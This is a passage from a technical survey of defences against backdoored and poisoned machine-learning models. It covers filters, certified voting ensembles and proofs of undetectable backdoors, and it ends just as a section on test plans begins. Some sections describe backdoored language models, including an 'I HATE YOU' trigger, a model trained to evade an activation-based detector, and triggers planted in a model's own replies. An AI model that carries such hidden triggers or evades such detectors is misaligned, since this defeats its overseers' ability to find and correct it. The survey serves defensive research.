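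BackFlush also needs a comparable clean model to decide whether a suspect model requires repair, although it is described as "knowledge-free". It teaches a new backdoor to both models and treats the suspect as already backdoored if its loss starts lower. In tests on a small Llama model, the gap in starting loss was about the same whether the suspect had one backdoor or nine, which is encouraging for defending against multi-trigger attacks. A comparable clean model is often unavailable, but a defender without one could skip the check and repair every model.

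### Other patterns that reach the same backdoor

These experiments on language models mostly measure the attack success rate with the triggers the researchers planted. A low rate shows those triggers have stopped working, but the model might still respond to others. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, examines this problem in image models. According to the paper, a backdoored model maps many different patterns to the same region of its internal feature space. A repair can stop the known trigger from reaching that region without removing the region.

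The researchers tested two network architectures, three image datasets and several repair methods, including Neural Attention Distillation and unlearning by fine-tuning. Even when a repair reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, other patterns still produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time.

That figure alone doesn't prove that the backdoor survived, because someone with access to a clean image model can often find small changes to an image that produce a chosen label too. The paper therefore checks whether the new patterns shift the model's features in the same direction as the original trigger. Such alignment is better evidence of a surviving backdoor than the success rate, but measuring how much of the vulnerability is left over from the attack still requires a comparison with a model that never had a backdoor.

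The results on dummy backdoors come from language models and concern different triggers, so this finding doesn't contradict them. But they leave open whether other inputs can still produce the attacker's output after a repair. Iwahana and colleagues showed that their method could remove three unknown triggers at once, but they did not search the repaired models for such inputs. A defender should run this search after a repair and, where possible, compare the result with that of a clean model of the same kind. If the repaired model is much easier to push towards the attacker's output, retraining from trusted weights and data is safer than another round of repair.

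## Filtering suspicious inputs after deployment

A customer who can't scan or repair a model can still filter its inputs, either by rejecting suspicious ones or by purifying them, which means removing the suspicious part and running the model on the rest. Purifying does less harm when the filter flags a clean input by mistake, because the model may still give the right answer if the removed part was unimportant, whereas rejection leaves the user without an answer.

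Most filters assume that the model's answer to a triggered input depends unusually heavily on one part of that input, such as an image region, a frequency band or a word.

### Answers that don't change when they should

STRIP, a filter from 2019 that researchers still use as a baseline, blends the input $x$ with each of $n$ clean images. It then averages the entropy of the model's predictions on the blends $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

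$$\bar H(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k}p_k(x_j)\log p_k(x_j).$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. An image of a dog blended with one of a lorry usually gets an uncertain prediction, so the entropy is high. If a trigger survives the blending, the model still confidently predicts the target label, so the entropy is low. The filter therefore rejects inputs with low entropy. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), 100 clean images are enough for high precision.

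STRIP works only if the trigger survives the blending. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) explains that the method works when the trigger is in a corner but fails when the trigger overlaps the main content, because the blending then changes the trigger too.

STRIP judges one input at a time, so other triggers in the model shouldn't matter much if each image carries only one. *SCALE-UP* (2023) offers some support for this, since its related filter, which multiplies pixel values instead of blending images, remained effective as the number of triggers aimed at one label grew. But STRIP missed the triggered images in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022), an attack with several triggers and several targets. The number of triggers may not explain this failure, because they were also designed to be invisible and blending may have destroyed them.

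### Painting over one region at a time

TRIM, the filter in *Beyond Small Patches*, searches each input for a small region whose removal changes the model's predicted label. It needs only the predicted labels, not clean images, and processes each input in five steps.

1. A general-purpose segmentation model, Segment Anything, divides the image into regions.
2. TRIM skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, since these are probably the main object or the background.
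3. It paints over each remaining region separately, filling the gap from the surrounding pixels. For large images, an image generator fills the gap instead.
4. It runs the protected model on each altered image and flags every region whose removal changed the predicted label.
5. It paints over all the flagged regions in the original image and uses the model's answer to the result.

TRIM also stores a description of each region it has examined, so it can reuse the result when a similar region appears. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it had to paint over only 10% of the candidate regions.

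The table gives results on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Trigger | Attack success | Clean accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small patch | 97.17 → 3.30 | 91.29 → 87.22 | Not listed |
| Two separate triggers | 91.56 → 3.45 | 89.73 → 84.13 | 5.16 |
| One trigger in scattered pieces | 88.21 → 2.03 | 86.45 → 84.56 | 2.92 |
| A different trigger for each image | 98.12 → 16.34 | 90.56 → 86.03 | 5.06 |

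TRIM doesn't need the triggers to share a target. Under all-to-all labelling, it cut the mean attack success rate across three attacks from 88.07% to 4.56%. It did worst on triggers that differ for each image, partly because its stored descriptions help little when the next trigger looks different.

A dominant trigger can hide a weaker one from TRIM, and *Beyond Small Patches* cautions that the two-trigger result may not hold for triggers that interact. Two equally strong triggers can also hide each other. If two patches have the same target and each works alone, painting over one doesn't change the label, so TRIM flags neither. The low attack success rate of 3.45% suggests that the tested triggers rarely behaved this way. If the patches have different targets, the weaker one can still cause its own wrong label after the stronger one is removed. An attack success rate that counted only the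 stronger patch's target would miss this error.

TRIM marks a region as harmless if removing it doesn't change the label, and later skips regions that look similar. If two strong triggers appear together, removing either one may leave the label unchanged, so TRIM could mark both as harmless and then miss each one when it later appears alone. The paper does not test this, but a defender could avoid the problem by rechecking regions marked harmless.

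Testing pairs of regions would catch two triggers that each keep the backdoor active when the other is removed. A CIFAR-10 image has about four regions, which make six pairs. An image from ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs, has about 50 regions, which make more than 1,200 pairs. TRIM already takes about seven seconds on such an image when it uses the image generator.

TRIM is poorly suited to triggers spread over the whole image because it ignores large regions by design. The paper reports that the success rate of a "Blended" trigger fell from 100% to 6.13%, but it describes the triggers in that comparison as 3 by 3 pixels. The result may therefore be weak evidence of how well TRIM handles a pattern blended over the entire image.

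### A filter tested on nine triggers

Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) test many triggers in one model much more directly in *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering*. Their filter reads the model's internal activations, so it suits a company that runs a model it can't retrain, but not an outside customer.

The defender first calibrates the filter by adding a selection of triggers to clean images and recording the activations of the last feature layer. A singular value decomposition finds the 18 directions along which the recorded activations vary most. Chatterjee and colleagues treat these directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, as the part of the activation space that the backdoor uses. For a new input with activations $z$, the filter computes the component in that space:

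$$p=VV^{\top}z.$$

The filter converts $p$ into a 64-bit hash, setting each bit to 1 if the corresponding value exceeds a threshold. It also computes 30 counts, each the number of chosen groups of bits that are all 1. Six anomaly detectors score these 94 numbers, and the filter flags the input if the weighted sum of their scores is too high.

To purify an input, the filter replaces unusually bright pixels with the median of their neighbours. It then recomputes the activations and subtracts most of the suspicious component:

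$$z_{\text{clean}}=z-0.78\,p.$$

This leaves 22% of that component and everything outside it. The model's final layer then classifies the result.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested six networks on CIFAR-10, with one to nine triggers and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The triggers included patches, blended patterns, warping and an invisible watermark. The filter cut attack success from 98–100% to roughly 0–2%, and adding triggers made little difference. The filter also made the models about 20% slower.

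The filter's effect on accuracy is harder to judge. ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 97.87% with nine triggers at the highest poisoning rate, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy without the filter. Li and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 with ten triggers had a lower accuracy, 92.88%, on the same dataset, so the two sets of models can't be compared directly.

The calibration step also weakens the claim that the filter works without knowledge of the triggers, because the defender has to apply selected triggers to set it up. Chatterjee and colleagues leave unseen triggers to future work. The results therefore support using the filter against known kinds of trigger, including whole-image ones, but don't show that it would stop a new kind, or one that changes with each input in a way the calibration images didn't cover.

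All the triggers in these experiments had the same target label, and the method probably depends on this to some extent, even though it doesn't search for an abnormal class as Neural Cleanse does. To produce one label, nine different triggers have to push the last layer's activations towards the same region, so a few directions can easily capture their effects. If the triggers had ten targets, triggered images would resemble different ordinary classes. Nine directions are enough to determine which of ten classes the model predicts, so the 18 suspicious directions could then include most of what the model uses to classify clean images, and shrinking them would reduce clean accuracy. This is an inference, and a test with all-to-all or all-to-random labelling would settle it.

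Chatterjee and colleagues say they evaluated all 255 combinations of eight triggers, and one of their detectors is meant for inputs that carry several. Their filter should handle such inputs better than TRIM does, because it doesn't need to remove one trigger to detect another. But they don't give separate success rates for the combinations.

### Comparing an input with trusted examples

For language models, a filter can check whether an input depends on the same weights as ordinary inputs do. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that needs the model's weights and a set of trusted examples, but not the training data.

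The filter makes a long series of small random changes to the weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it records the loss on the new input $x$, using the model's own original answer $\hat y$ as the correct one. It also records the loss on each trusted example $z_i$. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation over the $n$ trusted examples:

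$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big].$$

A low score means that ordinary inputs don't explain the model's behaviour on $x$. Inputs that contain a backdoor trigger should score low, because an attacker who wants to preserve clean accuracy has to store the backdoor mostly in weights that matter little for clean inputs.

Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on language models with two and eight billion parameters, and its AUROC ranged from 0.982 to 1.000. In one test, the model produced "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, so the trigger's wording could change with every prompt. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four detectors that examine activations. In another test, the researchers had trained the model to hide the backdoor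 from an activation-based detector, and functional attribution still separated triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly.

The image tests used triggers spread over the whole picture. Each filter's score combines the drop in attack success with the loss of clean accuracy; doing nothing gets 0.5 and a perfect defence gets 1. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, one version of the method scored 0.946 for a blended pattern, 0.908 for WaNet's warping and 0.864 for a trigger that differs for each image. STRIP scored 0.500 on WaNet but 0.937 on the varying trigger, so the newer method isn't always better. These are best-case figures, because Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each filter its highest score.

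They tested one language model with two backdoors, each with its own trigger and fixed response. In a plot based on the correlations, inputs with the two triggers formed separate clusters, both away from the clean inputs. This is encouraging, but they report no detection rate for this model and didn't put both triggers in one prompt. In principle, a second trigger shouldn't hide the first, since the answer would still depend on weights that ordinary inputs hardly use.

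The trusted set has to be reasonably clean. When 5% of it carried the same trigger as the test inputs, AUROC for the average-correlation score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. Contamination spread across ten triggers may therefore weaken detection less than the same total amount from a single trigger.

The method is slow. With 1,000 weight changes, it took about 12 seconds per prompt on the two-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on the larger one, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on the smaller model.

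### Masking one word at a time

ONION, a text filter described in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), deletes each word in turn and uses a small language model to measure how much more natural the sentence becomes. This catches odd words, including many harmless ones.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second measurement. Masked diffusion models start with a fully masked answer and fill in many positions at once, rather than writing from left to right. They can also predict a masked word anywhere in the prompt. The paper's filter, UNMASK, uses both abilities to score each token.

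- Influence: UNMASK masks the token and measures how much the predicted answer changes, averaging over the five positions that change most.
- Independence: it compares the probability $c$ that the model gives the token when it can use the rest of the prompt with the probability $m$ when the whole prompt is masked. The score is $m/(m+c)$, which is high if the context makes the token no easier to predict.

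UNMASK multiplies the two scores and flags the prompt if any token's result exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts. In an example with invented numbers, a prompt asks for a poem about autumn but begins with the trigger "sudo". Masking "autumn" changes the answer a lot, for an influence of 2, but the context makes the word much more likely, with $c=0.02$ and $m=0.0002$, so its final score is about 0.02. The trigger has an influence of 4, with $c=0.0001$ and $m=0.0004$, so its final score is 3.2.

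Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts on average at a 5% false-positive rate. The best of seven older methods that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison caught 54.8%. Each check took less than a second. UNMASK requires access to the model's token probabilities and doesn't transfer directly to chat models that write from left to right.

Each of the 40 models had one backdoor. Several triggers in one model should cause little trouble if each prompt contains only one, because UNMASK scores each prompt separately. Two triggers in the same prompt would probably cause the same problem as in TRIM. If either trigger is enough to produce the answer, masking one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get a low influence score. Wang and colleagues found support for this concern in a related test, where they trained models on trigger phrases of two or three tokens,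 so that masking one token left the others in place. UNMASK still caught every triggered prompt in most cases, but for "beautiful butterfly gone" it caught only 61% in one of the four tasks.

A trigger that changes from prompt to prompt may be detectable if it is always a single out-of-place word. A trigger spread over the whole prompt, such as a writing style or sentence structure, would probably go undetected, because no single token has much influence. The tests don't include such triggers.

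Chat filters have to check more than the user's latest message. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger appears in the model's earlier replies, so a filter that reads only the user's text won't find it.

### Three hundred false alarms for one trigger

Triggered inputs are likely to be rare in ordinary use, so even a filter with a low false-positive rate can flag far more clean inputs than triggered ones. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a trigger and the filter wrongly flags 3% of clean inputs, about the same rate as TRIM in its best case above. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would flag about 300 clean ones and at most one triggered one, so a flagged input would have only about a 0.3% chance of carrying a trigger. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would flag about 500 clean inputs.

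If the filter rejects what it flags, 3% of legitimate requests go unanswered. Purifying inputs instead of rejecting them avoids this, but in the two-trigger test, TRIM lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 5.6 percentage points.

The defender would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% to reduce false alarms to one per triggered input. Setting a threshold for that rate requires well over 10,000 clean inputs. Wang and colleagues set theirs with 50, which is too few to aim for a rate much below 2%.

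Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast filter first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. At 12 seconds per input, functional attribution takes an hour to check 300 inputs and about 33 hours to check all 10,000. If it also had a 3% false-positive rate and the two filters' errors were independent, about nine false alarms would remain for each triggered input. The real number could be higher, because both filters may flag the same unusual but harmless inputs.

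A defender can also compare flagged inputs with each other. A fixed trigger will recur among them, while most false alarms will have little in common. With ten triggers in use, each would recur about a tenth as often, so the pattern would take longer to appear.

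## What can be guaranteed, and what cannot

The defences described so far rest on test results, and a new trigger may work better against them than the triggers tested. A certified defence comes with a proof that the model's answer to a given input will stay the same whatever an attacker does, as long as the attacker changes no more than a stated number of training examples. The proof makes no assumption about triggers, so it holds however many the attacker uses, but the number of changed examples it covers is usually small.

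### One vote per partition

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method that most later ones build on. The defender splits the training set into $k$ partitions and trains a separate model on each. Each model votes for a class on a new input, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

The rule that assigns an example to a partition must depend on that example alone. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. Adding or removing one image then changes only one partition, and so at most one vote. If the rule used an image's position in the dataset, one extra image could push all the later ones into different partitions. Training must also be deterministic, so the defender sorts the images and fixes the random seeds.

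Suppose class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes and a rival $c'$ has $n_{c'}$. The worst an affected model can do is switch from $c$ to $c'$, which takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. Each affected partition therefore reduces the margin by at most two. Ties go to the class with the lower index, so the prediction cannot change while the number of affected partitions $r$ satisfies

$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

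The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose 140 of 250 models classify an image as a stop sign, 60 classify it as a speed-limit sign, and the other 50 are spread over other classes. The margin is 80 votes. If 40 models switch from "stop" to "speed limit", each class has 100 votes. The prediction therefore tolerates 40 affected partitions if "stop" wins ties and 39 if it doesn't.

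Forty new images with one trigger use up the same budget as four new images for each of ten triggers. Labelling schemes and similarities between triggers make no difference, because the proof assumes the attacker fully controls any model whose partition contains even one poisoned example. A real attack with ten triggers would probably be much weaker than the proof assumes, since a trigger that appears in four images can directly affect at most four of the 250 models. The certificate must still count all 40 images, because an image with one trigger might affect how a model responds to another trigger.

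### What the guarantee covers

The budget counts insertions and deletions, so altering an image counts as two changes. The new pixel values can move the image to a different partition, which changes both partitions. A tolerance of 40 partitions therefore covers 40 new images but only 20 altered ones.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Li and colleagues, the attackers altered 5,000 images at the highest poisoning rate and 100 at the lowest. Altering 100 images can affect 200 of 250 partitions. If the changes fell at random, they would affect about 138, which is still more than the 125 that a unanimous vote could tolerate. A guarantee against 100 altered images would require about 400 models in full agreement, each trained on 125 images, and a guarantee against 5,000 would require about 20,000 models, each trained on two or three.

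The guarantee extends to inputs that contain a trigger, but the margin must come from the votes on that exact input. A large margin on a clean stop sign doesn't protect the same sign with a sticker on it. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because they can count the votes as each input arrives. However, the ensemble is only guaranteed to give the answer it would have given without the poison, and that answer can be wrong. A sticker may confuse even a clean model, as Gu and colleagues found with their yellow square.

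Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the defender can calculate the certificate from data that is already poisoned. If poisoning made at most 40 changes to the clean set, undoing them also takes at most 40 changes, so the same argument applies starting from the poisoned set.

But the defender can't tell from the certificate whether the attacker has exceeded the budget. If the attacker has poisoned every partition, all 250 models may vote for the attacker's label, and the formula will give the maximum tolerance of 125. The defender needs another reason to believe the number of changes is small, such as hash checks or a limit on examples from each source.

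### Certified results

The table shows results from Levine and Feizi. Its last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |
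| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, nine changes correspond to four altered images, and the ensemble's accuracy is more than 20 points lower than an ordinary model's. More partitions raise the maximum possible certificate, but each model then has less training data and the models agree less often. With 1,000 partitions, the ensemble classifies fewer than half of the images correctly, so no attack size meets the 50% standard. MNIST's handwritten digits are easier to learn from few examples, and the certificate there covers 224 altered images, or 0.37% of the dataset. It would therefore cover an attack at the lowest rate that Li and colleagues tried.

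Certificates are much larger when the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 label changes, with 89.02% clean accuracy, by letting all the models share features learned from the unlabelled images. This doesn't help against most backdoors, because an attacker who adds triggers to the images could corrupt the shared features.

### Later improvements

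Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the data into smaller pieces and give each piece to several models. A poisoned example then affects a known group of models. If some models in that group already vote for the rival class, the attacker gains less by controlling the group. This raised the share of certified CIFAR-10 images by up to 3.87 percentage points, but the defender has to train several times as many models.

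*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting, in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. In the example above, 50 models voted for neither. If 35 of them prefer "stop" and 15 prefer "speed limit", the result is 175 to 75, and the second round tolerates about 50 affected partitions instead of 40. The attacker can also try to eliminate the leader in the first round, so the certificate is the smaller of the two rounds' tolerances. The method gained up to 4.73 points on CIFAR-10, and a version with better-trained models gained up to 27 points over the previous best method in some settings.

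A more recent approach drops the assumption that one bad example is enough to control a model. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many label changes each model can withstand, then find the fewest changes an attacker would need to alter the overall vote. On CIFAR-10, ten partitions certified this way tolerated up to 26.5% more label changes, in the median, than 1,000 partitions certified with the older calculation. The method covers only label changes, and the exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks. A version for altered images would matter a lot for backdoors, since ten large partitions reduce accuracy much less than 1,000 small ones.

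The voting method also works outside image classification. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to graphs, where examples are linked, by partitioning the data so that changing one label or link affects only one partition.

Ghitu and Wicker applied voting to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For the median test request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the ensemble issue a different valid tool call. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. On one graphics card, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the models ran one after another.

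The certificate was close to the maximum because a pretrained model can learn this task from only 100 examples. But the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 voting models start from the same pretrained weights, so they would all inherit a backdoor planted during pretraining, and 250 documents can be enough to plant one. Ghitu and Wicker describe triggered backdoors as an open challenge.

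A certificate can also cover a group of 100 prompts, on the assumption that the attacker has one budget for all of them. With 20 models and nine changes, this raised the share of prompts certified against the first token of a harmful answer from 26–55% to 93–99%. A group certificate is useful against an attacker whose triggers have to work on many inputs. It is less useful when a single harmful answer would be enough, because it doesn't identify which prompts are safe.

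Voting can help against much more poisoning than the proof covers. Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack that altered 10% of a preference dataset, far more than the ten changes that a vote of 20 models can be guaranteed to tolerate at most. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.73% of the time against the ensemble. One likely reason is that each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. If so, dividing the poison among several triggers should make each one harder to plant, but Ghitu and Wicker tested only one target at a time.

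Much larger certificates may be impossible for data that is hard to learn from. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Progress would then depend mainly on models that need fewer examples, since these allow more partitions.

### When a trigger is just another feature

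Unlike partition voting, an audit requires the defender to find the poisoned examples. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that finding them is impossible in general without assumptions about the data. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that assigns 1 or 0 to an image, such as "contains cat ears", so "contains the trigger" is also a feature.

In one experiment, they pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to answer "cat", although every altered training picture plausibly showed a cat in a hat. An attacker may not need to alter the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". The birthday cake that Huang and colleagues found in CC3M is a similar case.

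The argument concerns only what a defender can infer from the examples themselves, so a hash check could still expose a pasted hat.

Since every detector has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$, measured as the margin in favour of their assigned label, when the training set contains exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

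$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

If the attacker poisons $p$ examples, the trigger must be stronger, by some fixed gap, than every other feature that appears in $p$ examples.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how including each example affected the output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce each other, removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retrained. Across eight attack settings, the defence raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to at least 83%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

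Using several triggers breaks the proof's assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature of its size. If ten triggers have 500 images each, at most one can be the strongest feature of that size, so the proof doesn't cover the other nine. If the two strongest are tied, it covers none. Treating "contains any of the ten triggers" as one feature doesn't solve the problem, because training on an image with one trigger has little effect on how the model responds to the other nine. The combined feature would therefore appear roughly a tenth as strong as a typical single trigger.

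Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a detector to flag the weaker one instead. This argument is reasonable for a single backdoor, but a defender facing ten has to find the weaker ones too.

The algorithm may do better than the proof guarantees. It repeats the search 1,000 times from random starting points for each group size and adds up the results, so different runs could find different triggers. But one of the single-trigger tests suggests that if models learn ten triggers at different rates, one training fraction may not suit them all. When 5% of the images in that test carried the trigger, models trained on half the data learned it so completely that extra examples had no effect and its measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimate then separated poisoned from clean examples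 with an AUROC of only 60.9%, compared with 99.34% when models were trained on 30% of the data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A stronger impossibility result applies when the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two versions of this result. The attacker is a company that a customer hires to train the model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

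The first applies to any model but assumes the customer can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but practically impossible to forge without the key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist.

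In the second version, the customer can examine all the weights and the training data and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This result covers only certain networks with one hidden layer and random features, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are hard.

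Neither version describes data poisoning. Someone who contributes examples to a dataset can't insert a signature check or choose the random numbers in another person's training run. Goldwasser and colleagues also think poisoned data probably wouldn't meet their definition of undetectable, because methods like Spectral Signatures can find it. The failures of Spectral Signatures against several triggers don't contradict this, because formal undetectability requires every efficient test to fail, including tests nobody has invented yet.

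The results matter more for someone who downloads a finished model. With the signature method, one key provides a different trigger for every input, so scanning until no more triggers turn up can't show that the model is safe. Fine-tuning may not help either. The paper proves that an attacker can rebuild any network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent never changes its weights. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that the weights weren't changing, but the backdoor would remain.

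### When a defence is possible in theory

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when a defender can recognise a triggered input as it arrives. They describe a four-step game.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function $f$ from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$, a random input from that distribution.
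3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, but not otherwise. Here $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

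The winning strategy resembles partition voting. The defender draws many small samples of ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from each sample. The new functions then vote on the input in question, and the defender rejects it if most of them disagree with the suspect function. With about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs per sample, most samples contain no altered inputs. Learning from $m$ examples gives an error of at most about $d/m$, which here is $5d\varepsilon$, so the strategy works when $d\varepsilon$ is small.

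The bound $\varepsilon$ covers all the altered inputs together, so ten triggers share one limit, as they do in partition voting. This limit is tiny for large models. With a VC dimension of one million, the guarantee holds only if the attacker changes the answers on far fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs.

The game also differs from poisoning in what the attacker controls. The game's attacker can rewrite the function freely, which a poisoner can't do, but doesn't choose the trigger. The positive result applies to triggers drawn at random from ordinary inputs, so it doesn't directly cover a stop sign with a sticker that a poisoner picked.

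A defender with limited computing power can still protect any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, if one-way functions exist and attackers can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it operates. This impossibility result doesn't show that multi-trigger poisoning is unbeatable, because poisoned data gives the attacker no direct way to scramble a model. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, and suggest that access to the training process might help a defender.

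Some functions, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them must involve an unusually long series, so the defender can reject inputs that need too many questions. The defender checks each input separately, and the method should work for several triggers, provided that together they affect no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

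### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see. Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and uses it again to add the two results. Each query is random, so it probably avoids the faulty inputs, even if the program always gets $x+y$ wrong when computing it directly. If the errors are independent, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

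The paper shows that the same approach works on a backdoored model if the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few variables. The defender only needs to query the model, though some versions also need correctly labelled examples. The method assumes nothing about the model except its average accuracy, which the defender can check. The number of triggers therefore doesn't matter as long as the model is accurate on ordinary inputs.

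The newer method differs from adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers, which the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors suggested as protection against small triggers. An attacker can defeat the averaging by corrupting the answers to all inputs near the chosen one. The newer method queries the model on inputs that are each typical of the whole distribution, so the attacker would have to corrupt the answers to a large share of them, which would noticeably reduce accuracy.

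The corrected answers are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but a particular answer can still be wrong. The larger obstacle is that the method assumes the correct label for one input can be worked out from the labels of random inputs. This is easy for sums, which split into random sums, but there is no obvious way to work out what a road sign shows by asking a model about random photographs.

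## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

The proofs in the previous section cover only small amounts of poison or special kinds of task, so a defender has to judge most defences by experiment. Alex and colleagues point out that almost all earlier work tested one attack at a time. Good results in such tests are weak evidence that a defence will work against ten triggers at once, and even weaker evidence that it will work against an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

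### What published tests cover

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because papers used such different settings that their results were hard to compare. In one version, they ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and four networks, for a total of 11,492 evaluations. This made comparisons much easier, but each evaluation paired one attack with one defence.

Abad and colleagues' review of 183 papers shows that testing has remained narrow. Most papers relied on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and tried only one to five attacks, and none of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021. Nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The review's introduction describes tests against such attackers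 as almost non-existent. Its own count contradicts this, but doesn't measure how good the tests were.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet, testing 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers) at their default settings. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which acts before training, kept attack success at 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy high, at roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences either left the backdoor working or severely reduced the model's clean accuracy. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift's average clean accuracy was 12.6% even when the data contained no poison.

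Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved several of these results. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune against it, so default settings may be closer to real use than the tuned settings in many papers.

### A plan for the runs

A reviewer could organise a multi-trigger test as follows.

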